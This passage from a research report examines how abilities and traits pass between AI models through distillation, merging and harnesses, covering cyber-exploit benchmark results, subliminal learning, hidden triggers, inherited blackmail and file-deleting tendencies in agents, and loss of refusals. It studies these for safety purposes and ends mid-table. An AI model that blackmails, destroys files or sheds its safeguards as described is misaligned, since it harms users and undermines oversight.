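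ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that outcome for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

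The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so these figures probably overstate what any of the models could do against a well-run company.

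It is hard to say what fraction of an ability a model has, because the answer depends on the measure. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 has about 60% of the leading models' ability measured by steps completed, but about 15% measured by finished attacks. On ExploitBench, it has none of their ability if only the most serious outcome counts. Long tasks also magnify small differences. A model that has a 99% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and can't retry, finishes 72% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes only 19% of the time. A student could therefore match its teacher closely on single steps and still be far less dangerous in a long attack. A modest improvement in the student's reliability could then close most of that gap.

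The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness in exploits. This is plausible because a model distilled from the public Fable would have few good examples of exploits to learn from. But a developer that did all its own training and concentrated on ordinary coding could get the same uneven results.

Testers have also estimated how many months open models lag behind the frontier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's broader measure in April 2026. A developer can shorten such a gap by copying, doing better research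 or using more chips, and the estimates don't distinguish between these.

#### Why a score does not show the teacher's share

Suppose a base model scores 40% on a test before distillation and 70% afterwards, and its teacher scores 80%. Saying that distillation transferred seven-eighths of the teacher's ability would overstate the transfer, because the base model could already answer 40% of the questions. Even the 30-point gain may overstate the teacher's contribution, since the student might have improved by practising similar problems without that teacher.

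A fair test needs a control: a second copy of the same base model that trains on the same problems, with answers from some other source. The teacher's contribution, as a share of what there was left to gain, is then

share of the gap closed = (student − control) / (teacher − control)

If the control scores 55%, the teacher's answers added 15 points and closed 60% of the remaining 25-point gap. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-weight models came close to this design, but its control had no teacher and also used a different training method. To run the experiment on Kimi K3, an outsider would need to know what data Moonshot trained on and have a version of the model from before that training.

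Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve without a new base model. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product, and reports scores more than double GLM-5.2's on exploitation benchmarks. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai credits reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks. Post-training can also include training on a teacher model's answers, and the final score would not show which method had produced the gain.

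Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these figures when Z.ai announced them in August.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, sometimes by giving the model an early clue and sometimes only by supporting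 a conclusion it had already reached. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without being especially good at analysing unfamiliar programs, so a high score on such a test may be weak evidence of skill on new ones. Irregular has seen the same effect of memorisation in closed models.

Knowing which model was the teacher doesn't tell us how much it contributed. Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Tom's Hardware cites a report that describes this as early training data. The two accounts are compatible because, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the teachers' data was used at the start of post-training, which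 follows a much longer initial phase of training on general text.

Inkling learned from 45 trillion tokens in that first round. After training it on the teachers' examples, Thinking Machines spent most of its post-training computing on reinforcement learning and collected more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The examples may have mattered a great deal as a starting point for those attempts, or the model might have become about as capable without them. Thinking Machines would have to train another version without the teachers' data to find out. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company says Inkling is not the strongest model available. Its use of Kimi K2.5 is therefore evidence that American companies also distil Chinese models, but not that distillation produces a frontier model.

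### What survives a merge

Anyone who has the weights can usually afford to merge models, but it is uncertain how much of each specialist's ability will survive. Hammoud and colleagues used TIES to make biology and mathematics merges that were more accurate in the specialist's field than either parent. Other merges lose much of their parents' ability.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, investigated why. They asked a Llama model with 3 billion weights 1,931 factual questions, each with eight possible answers, and it got 1,107 right. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate adapter on the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, and 639 of these adapters corrected the model's answer.

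They then merged each adapter with random groups of the others and checked whether the merged model still got that adapter's question right. An adapter's mergeability score is the average result:

mergeability = average of f(base weights + merged update)

Here f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average is over the random groups. An adapter whose correction survives seven merges out of ten scores 0.7. The scores did not spread around the average as they would if every adapter's correction had the same chance of surviving, so some adapters are easier to merge than others.

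The best predictor of whether an adapter's correction would survive a merge was how close the base model had been to the right answer before training. The researchers measured this as the gap between the probability of the base model's most probable answer and that of the correct one. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.35, the gap is 0.05, and the correction has a good chance of surviving. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.02, the gap is 0.58, and the correction is less likely to survive.

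The pattern also held for whole tasks. The researchers tested adapters for 81 language tasks, each at least 99% accurate on its own task when used alone on a Mistral model. Adapters tended to keep more of their accuracy after merging if the base model already did fairly well on their task. The size of an adapter's weight changes was a poor predictor of how well it merged, although the adapters that merged worst had made unusually large changes.

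Whether an adapter survived merging depended surprisingly little on the other adapters in the merge. Adapters that had survived every merge in the first experiment continued to survive at a nearly constant rate, even when the researchers combined them with adapters that merged badly. The merging method did matter. In tests on a Qwen model, simple averaging left more adapters with high scores than TIES did, and TIES left more than KnOTS, a method designed for adapters.

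These findings fit the suggestion by Yu and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has. They also weaken the claim that merging can put any ability into any related model. A merge will probably lose more of a skill that is almost entirely new to the base model than of one the base nearly has. However, the evidence is a correlation found in small models on simple tasks, so it can't establish that a particular dangerous skill would be lost. A builder who wants only one specialist's skill can also avoid merging by attaching that specialist's adapter to its base model, which keeps the whole ability.

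### What joined layers add

Bansal and colleagues' experiment with strings and numbers gives a rough estimate of how much knowledge gets through a connection. The source model recalled a single string's number 98.1% of the time, so it would supply all the numbers for a three-string problem correctly about 94% of the time. The joined system solved 84.3% of its problems. If the problems typically had three strings, most of the source model's knowledge got through, and some of the errors must have come from the connection or from the anchor's arithmetic.

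The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. Joining Google's PaLM2-S to a smaller model trained on languages with little written material improved results by up to 13 percentage points on tasks such as translating those languages into English. Joining PaLM2-S to a model trained on code improved code generation and explanation by 40% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 20% to 28%. That was about as good as fully fine-tuning PaLM2-S on code.

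In the code experiment, joining the layers replaced an expensive round of training. Owners of restricted models don't publish the weights, so for those models these results mostly show what a developer could do with its own models or what someone could do with stolen ones.

### One model in two harnesses

When a builder calls a source model as a component, the model keeps all its abilities. How much of them the finished product can use depends on the harness, and the difference can be large. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that measures progress in AI, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its best scores were 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

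ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal in as few moves as possible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the harnesses differ:

- The Standard harness treats models from every company the same way. It provides all the information required to solve a game and lets the model carry forward any notes it chooses to write.
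- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and when the conversation grows too long it uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part so that the model can still draw on it.

A person playing under conditions like those of the Standard harness would forget the thinking behind each move after making it and would have to rely on written notes. Developers can also set how much a model reasons before it answers. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

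| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter.

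A tester can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points to every Standard score. For the same model on the same games, changing the harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The gain also varies between models. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. Even with the better harness, Sol scored well below what Astra later scored in the Standard one, though on a different set of games. Astra's high score therefore came from both a better model and a better harness.

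Comparisons that mix harnesses hide how much of the difference comes from the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% using the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes, so neither is the true one. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same treatment. The adapter is better for judging what a product built on Astra could do, because builders can use the same features. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%, Astra would need them under one test but not the other. Testers looking for dangerous abilities should use the strongest harness they can get, and test again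 when a better one appears.

Some builders claim that a good harness can also make up for a weaker model. In June, the Chinese security company 360 said it had matched Mythos at finding software flaws by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. CNA notes that nobody had independently verified this. If such claims are true, restricting access to one powerful model would provide less protection than the model's lead on a standard benchmark suggests.

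The harness can also strengthen the position of the model's owner. ARC Prize's adapter preserved hidden reasoning between moves, but ARC Prize could not see it. A customer who uses the same features gets nearly all of Astra's ability on these games, but only while OpenAI provides those features. A distiller who saves the visible answers doesn't get the reasoning that helped produce them.

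## Whether unwanted traits and safeguards pass from teacher to student

When a developer distils a teacher model's mathematical skill into a student, the student may also acquire some of the teacher's unwanted traits, such as a political slant or a habit of deleting files. It may also fail to acquire traits the developer wants to keep, such as the teacher's refusal to help with dangerous requests. Experiments since 2025 have found that both can happen even if the training data looks harmless.

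### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments as a preprint in July 2025 and in Nature in April 2026. They gave a teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, a preference for owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format. The student started as the same model without the preference and trained only on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for controls, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

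The researchers also used teachers with emergent misalignment, which is general bad behaviour that can result from fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students trained on these teachers' numbers became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with known bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The effect also occurs with code and written-out reasoning, which developers are much more likely than number lists to use for distillation.

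Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references to the teachers' traits. Alex Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait a list came from.

Hickok's doubt is more justified for ordinary text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) examined a variant in which the teacher answers everyday requests and a filter is meant to remove any answer that hints at the teacher's preference. When the teacher favoured Catholicism, about one in 200 of the filtered answers still contained a telltale word such as "grace" or "reverence". When the researchers filtered new data with a stricter judge, some students named Catholicism only about half as often. Part of what looks like subliminal learning from ordinary text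 is therefore probably learning from hints that the filter missed, but this explanation is much less plausible for lists of numbers.

### Why the teacher and student normally need the same base

Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed from teacher to student through numbers mainly when the two shared a base model. They also tested the effect of a shared starting point in a small network, an experiment that Feng and colleagues repeated. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, and it also learns to recognise digits.

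Cloud and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which the teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher takes one small training step, and the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. They proved that, to a first approximation, the student's step can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever inputs the student trains on.

To see why, let L be a loss that falls as a model shows more of the trait. The teacher's step is δ = −ε∇L, where ε is small and the minus sign means that the step lowers the loss. If J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, the teacher's outputs move by about Jδ. A student that trains to reduce its squared difference from those outputs takes the step

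student's step = η Jᵀ J δ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The student's trait loss changes by approximately

∇L · (η Jᵀ J δ) = −(η/ε) ‖J δ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the loss either falls or stays the same.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is a + 3b, and the number it writes is 2a − b. Training the teacher to prefer owls adds 0.1 to a and 0.3 to b, which raises its preference by 1 and lowers its number by 0.1. The student trains only on this lower number. Training lowers the student's number by changing each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the number, for example by subtracting 0.02 from a and adding 0.01 to b. This raises the student's preference for owls by 0.01, although owls played no part in its training.

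Suppose the student comes from another base model, whose liking for owls follows the same formula but which writes the number 2a + b. Lowering this number means subtracting 0.02 from a and 0.01 from b, so the student's liking for owls falls by 0.05. The guarantee depends on both models using their weights in the same way. Cloud compares a network to pushpins joined by strings. Pulling one string into the teacher's position also pulls the other pins closer to the teacher's, provided the two arrangements were nearly the same at the start.

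The theorem covers a single small training step, so it doesn't predict how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps. It also doesn't rule out transfer between different base models. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen model with a preference for cats write a million lists of numbers, then trained another copy of Qwen and a Llama model on them. Qwen named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. Llama named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two models is very large.

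A company that distils a rival's closed model into its own base model is therefore unlikely to pick up much from meaningless details in the rival model's answers. The risk is greater for the many developers who use one version of a popular open model to write training data for another version of the same model.

### Steering vectors

The theorem gives a reason for the student to move towards its teacher but doesn't identify what changes inside the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed that the change is mostly a shift in the student's activations like the one a steering vector produces. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, such as sounding happier or more like a pirate. They argue that instructing a teacher to love cats changes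 its activations in much the same way as adding a steering vector, and that the student learns to produce a similar shift by itself.

They measured the two shifts as averages over the same prompts:

teacher's vector = average of (activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

student's vector = average of (trained student's activations − original model's activations)

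Both models received the neutral instruction for the second measurement. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. When a student trained on a neutral model's numbers instead, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

The researchers then altered the vectors to test whether they caused the effect. When they kept the cat instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations as it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, the trait transferred. In a trained student, undoing the shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait. One vector therefore accounts for most of the effect in these experiments, but not all.

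This explains how numbers can transmit a liking for cats. The vector makes a teacher mention cats, but it also changes the teacher's output in ways that mean nothing to a reader, such as slightly altering which number is likely to follow 437. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the altered numbers, and training a student on those is enough to recover much of the vector. Another family of models represents cats differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't produce the same liking. When Blank and colleagues added vectors for ten traits to OLMo, another open model, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same traits.

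The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer those whose vectors could change the original Qwen model's favourite. Vectors for rabbits, frogs, raccoons and giraffes did not change its favourite, and none of those preferences transferred. But Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs strongly in the same Qwen model, using the smallest possible adapter and a carefully chosen learning rate, so a trait that fails to transfer under one training setup may transfer under another.

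Blank and colleagues reported two other limits in their experiments with language models. Preferences transferred only when they trained an adapter instead of all the weights, and only when the training software scaled each weight's steps separately. Feng and colleagues found that these limits also disappeared with enough data. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on all its weights. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights transferred the preference strongly too. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't scale the steps this way, worked with 100,000 different lists but failed when the researchers repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of training steps. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the vector from noisy measurements,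 which would help explain why more lists help so much.

In these experiments, a small adapter was the riskiest choice when the dataset was small, although a developer might choose one out of caution because it limits how much the model can change. A liking for cats is apparently a simple enough change for a small adapter to learn, and the adapter has less room to memorise individual lists instead.

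Subliminal learning can also transmit more serious traits than a favourite animal. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment with a hidden trigger, in which the teacher answered in French if a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for lists of numbers acquired the trigger, most strongly when trained with fairly small adapters, but never when all their weights were trained. Another teacher had learned to count letters, and its students got better at counting letters after training only on its answers to ordinary requests. A builder who tests only for the teacher's own trait may miss related changes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students' preferences for similar animals, cities or colours also rose, often by more than their preference for the teacher's favourite.

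### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced a similar effect without a teacher. They used a random-number generator to answer 19,990 requests to continue a list. Training a small Llama model on all of these examples barely changed how often it named the elephant as its favourite animal.

They then estimated whether training on each number in the replies pushed the model towards or away from naming the elephant. They trained a fresh copy of the model on the same replies, but masked the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from elephants. The masked numbers stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. This copy named the elephant 80% of the time, up from 17% before training. Masking the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants reduced the rate to almost zero, and masking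 numbers at random made little difference.

Long and Paulo call their work preliminary and are unsure why the method works. A likely explanation is that training on any number also slightly shifts the model's other preferences, because the same weights affect both its number predictions and its preferences. In random data these shifts mostly cancel out, but masking some of the numbers stops the shifts from cancelling. A teacher that prefers owls could have the same effect by writing numbers that shift the student towards owls slightly more often than chance.

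The result makes it less likely that the numbers form a secret code that a better filter could detect. Masking different tenths of the ranked numbers changed the elephant rate steadily from one end of the ranking to the other, so the effect didn't depend on a few special numbers. The most effective numbers also differed between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe, so a blacklist made for one student would be of little use for another.

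It also shows that somebody could plant a preference by choosing data, without writing any of it. But this would take considerable access, because Long and Paulo ranked the numbers using a copy of the model that had already trained on the full dataset. When they used the original model instead, masking raised the elephant rate to only 25–28%.

### Hereditary traits in Gemini

In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that traits had passed between Gemini models through much more ordinary training data. The researchers had found that removing examples of an unwanted trait from an older model's answers often did surprisingly little to stop a new model that trained on them from acquiring it. They studied three of these hereditary traits in Gemini 3 Flash:

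- **Negative emotion.** Testers told the model again and again that it was wrong, and another model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** The model summarised documents from 2026, and testers counted how often it doubted that the year really was 2026.
- **Blackmail.** A highly contrived scenario gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone.

A trait like this could come from the base model, the prompts or the teacher's answers. To separate these, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that didn't show the traits, and trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on several sets of answers to them. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The teacher's answers were therefore the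 main cause of these two traits. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

The researchers then changed the teacher for only some of the 10,000 prompts. For 540 of them, Gemini's answer, Olmo's answer or both involved role-play. Training the student on Olmo's answers to these prompts and Gemini's answers to the rest removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect on it. The same pattern held for date confusion, using 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date.

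Replacing an answer works better than deleting it because the student gets an example of different behaviour. After a deletion, the student has no example for that kind of request and has to generalise from Gemini's other answers, which may still resemble those of a model that role-plays or doubts the date. DeepMind's researchers aren't sure exactly what the remaining answers transmit. In one test, Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused were enough to increase blackmail.

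The researchers count their results as evidence against subliminal learning in the strict sense, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial weights. The students also showed less date confusion than Gemini 3.1 Pro but more blackmail, so they didn't simply copy their teacher.

An independent replication with open models found that such traits can pass between model families, though not reliably. Training on answers from a Gemma model that chose blackmail almost every time raised the blackmail rate of a Nemotron student from about 5% to 26%, but a student built on a Qwen base almost never chose it. Deleting the role-play prompts from Nemotron's data again had no effect, while replacing the answers with those of another model lowered the rate to about 9%. In the replication's test of political censorship, a Llama student trained on a Qwen model's answers denied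 about 35% of documented facts on topics that the Chinese government censors, up from 1% before training, even though a filter had removed the few answers about China from the training data.

### Agents that delete files

An unwanted trait does more damage in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. They then had the teacher write 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as reading files or generating reports. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge".

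The student, another copy of Llama, trained on what was left. The researchers tested it on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder action, such as archiving it. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of that difference was unrelated to the teacher's tendency to delete. The teacher wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and a student that copies this style may delete a file because it acts before looking. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced the destructive actions with reversible ones. The control teacher's student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

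In a more realistic test, agents could investigate before acting, and the software carried out their commands. The table shows the share of attempts in which an agent permanently destroyed something.

| Agent | Attempts that ended in destruction |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 6.4% |
| Student of the control teacher | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 33.9% |

The comparison with the control matters more, and it still shows a large effect. But results varied widely between training runs. In the first test, three students from the same recipe chose destruction in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. The evidence for transfer between model families is weak. When the researchers used a Qwen student with the Llama teacher, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students chose destruction less often than the original Qwen model.

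A second model checked 1,200 filtered plans for any hint of destruction and found one, but removing it didn't reduce the average effect. Dang and colleagues suggest that the original filter may itself transmit some information. It discarded many of the deletion teacher's plans and hardly any of the control teacher's, so the remaining set of tasks partly reflected the teacher's habit. Long and Paulo's masking experiment makes this more plausible, since it changed a model's preferences only by selecting from random data. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because the filter kept most of the larger models' plans and the habit still transferred.

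When the researchers trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, its students did not learn this rule. The French-speaking teacher's hidden trigger did transfer, but its students had trained on the teacher's probabilities, which carry much more information than text. The deletion teacher with the trigger had also learned its rule less firmly than the French-speaking teacher. Students of the ordinary deletion teacher mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

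### Whether refusals survive distillation

A student can lose its refusals without anyone trying to remove them. The distillation loss depends only on the student's answers to the training prompts, so if those prompts are all harmless, training doesn't penalise the student for becoming more willing to answer harmful ones. The weights that produce refusals can then change along with the rest. A student that starts from a chat model already refuses many requests and may lose some of those refusals during training, while one that starts from a raw base model has few to lose and depends on the training data to supply them.

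*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Prompt templates, the fixed wording that developers put around each request, could make this safety problem worse. The study trained only adapters, so the size of the effect might differ when developers train all the weights.

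*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a larger loss in a Llama 3 model trained on answers from Meditron, a medical model. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the original Llama model gave 23 unsafe answers, Meditron gave 33, and the student gave 43. A student can therefore end up less safe than both its teacher and the model it started from. Because Meditron's own safeguards were weak, the experiment can't show what would happen with a safer teacher.

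Including refusals in the data doesn't always solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them harder to trick in several languages, but they became easier to trick. Attacks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the paper suggests distillation may have amplified the teacher's few failures.

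In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how a student's refusals depend on its teacher's. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 as teachers and made them less likely to refuse by steering their activations. Each teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same chat model on the answers. The table shows how many of 100 attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

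| Steering away from refusal | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The first row is the most encouraging result, because distillation from teachers with intact safeguards barely weakened the students' refusals. But the students started with the same refusals as their teachers, so the result shows only that refusals can survive distillation. It doesn't show whether they can pass to a model that lacks them.

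The other rows show that a student can inherit a teacher's weakened refusals from harmless answers. König and colleagues measure how much of the damage passes on:

transfer ratio = (student of weakened teacher − student of intact teacher) / (weakened teacher − intact teacher)

For Qwen at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. For Llama it is 0.32. The Llama student also stayed safe until its teacher was badly compromised. At a steering strength of 0.15, 45 attacks succeeded against the teacher and only 5 against the student. A chat model's own safety training can therefore resist a good deal of bad influence, but how much depends on the model. With only 100 prompts, small differences between rows mean little.

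Models that learn to reason from a teacher show mixed changes in other kinds of behaviour, which a single safety score would hide. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared them with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, toxic replies were slightly more common (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotyped replies were about twice as common (10.5% against 4.9%). But in one test of whether attackers could extract private information, the leak rate was lower (49.7% against 96.5%).

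Together, these tests make it plausible that illicit copies will lose safeguards, as Anthropic expects. But the loss isn't inevitable, because a developer can choose to distil safety as well. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that researchers had steered into refusing almost all requests, including harmless ones. Its students learned the safety behaviour without learning to refuse the 805 harmless requests in a standard test.

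*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to repair a model that lost its refusals while learning a new skill. The original, safer version of the model serves as the teacher for harmful prompts and the damaged version as the teacher for ordinary tasks, so that training restores refusals while preserving the new skill. A builder who distils a closed model into an open chat model could use this method without help from the closed model's owner, because the original chat model can be the safety teacher. A builder who started from a raw base model would have to find a safe teacher elsewhere.

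## Whether the combined system's behaviour can be predicted from its parts

Testing would be much cheaper if builders could work out how a combined system will behave from tests of the models that went into it. For merging, the simplest guess is that the merge keeps each parent's behaviour in proportion to that parent's share of the mix. If parent A has a share of 1 − λ and parent B has a share of λ, then

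expected rate = (1 − λ) × A's rate + λ × B's rate

where the rate is how often a model does whatever the tester is measuring. Suppose A gives harmful answers to 50% of a set of questions, B gives harmful answers to none of them, and B's share is 0.4. The merge should give harmful answers to 30% of the questions, which means it keeps 60% of A's habit.

This guess is reasonable for very small changes to the weights, because a network's outputs then change roughly in proportion, but it can't be right in general. The seven-model merge that Hammoud and colleagues tested was less safe than any of its parents, whereas a weighted average is never lower than the lowest number in it.

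A combined system can be unpredictable in three senses, and each requires a different response. First, nobody may be able to calculate its behaviour from results for the parts, but a builder can find out by testing the finished system. Second, a small change in the mix or the questions may give a very different result, so the builder has to test many versions. Third, standard tests may miss the behaviour altogether. More tests of the same kind don't help then, and a builder whose system has passed has little reason to try a different kind.

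### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence on the proportional guess concerns an unintended trait of the parent models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

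Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it didn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o write incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on them. The incorrect answers made the copies broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and people checking the data are more likely to overlook subtle errors.

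Wang and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' activations that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to bring out a character that the model had already learned from its original training text. This may be why the effect was easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

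The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the question. When *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on wrong career advice and tested it on 44 questions, the rate varied widely and was generally highest for questions about safety and harm. A tester who asks only a few questions could easily get a misleading rate.

### Merging misaligned models

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) investigates how merging affects this trait. Zhou and Rodolà used public adapters for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, some trained on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice. A model with the medical adapter gives bad answers to medical questions, as it was trained to, but it also gives malicious answers to general questions. They used eight general questions and a medical version of each. One general question comes from a user who feels bored,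 and its medical version comes from someone bored in a hospital.

They first merged the medical adapter with the financial one. The two were trained on different material but shared the broad misalignment, and the proportional formula was fairly accurate here. At every mixing weight they tried, the merged adapter had between 83% and 96% of the predicted broad misalignment.

They then took a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task, scaled its changes to the same size as a misaligned adapter's, and merged the two. The table shows how much of each model's original broad misalignment remained after the merge.

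| Benign partner's share | Proportional guess | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
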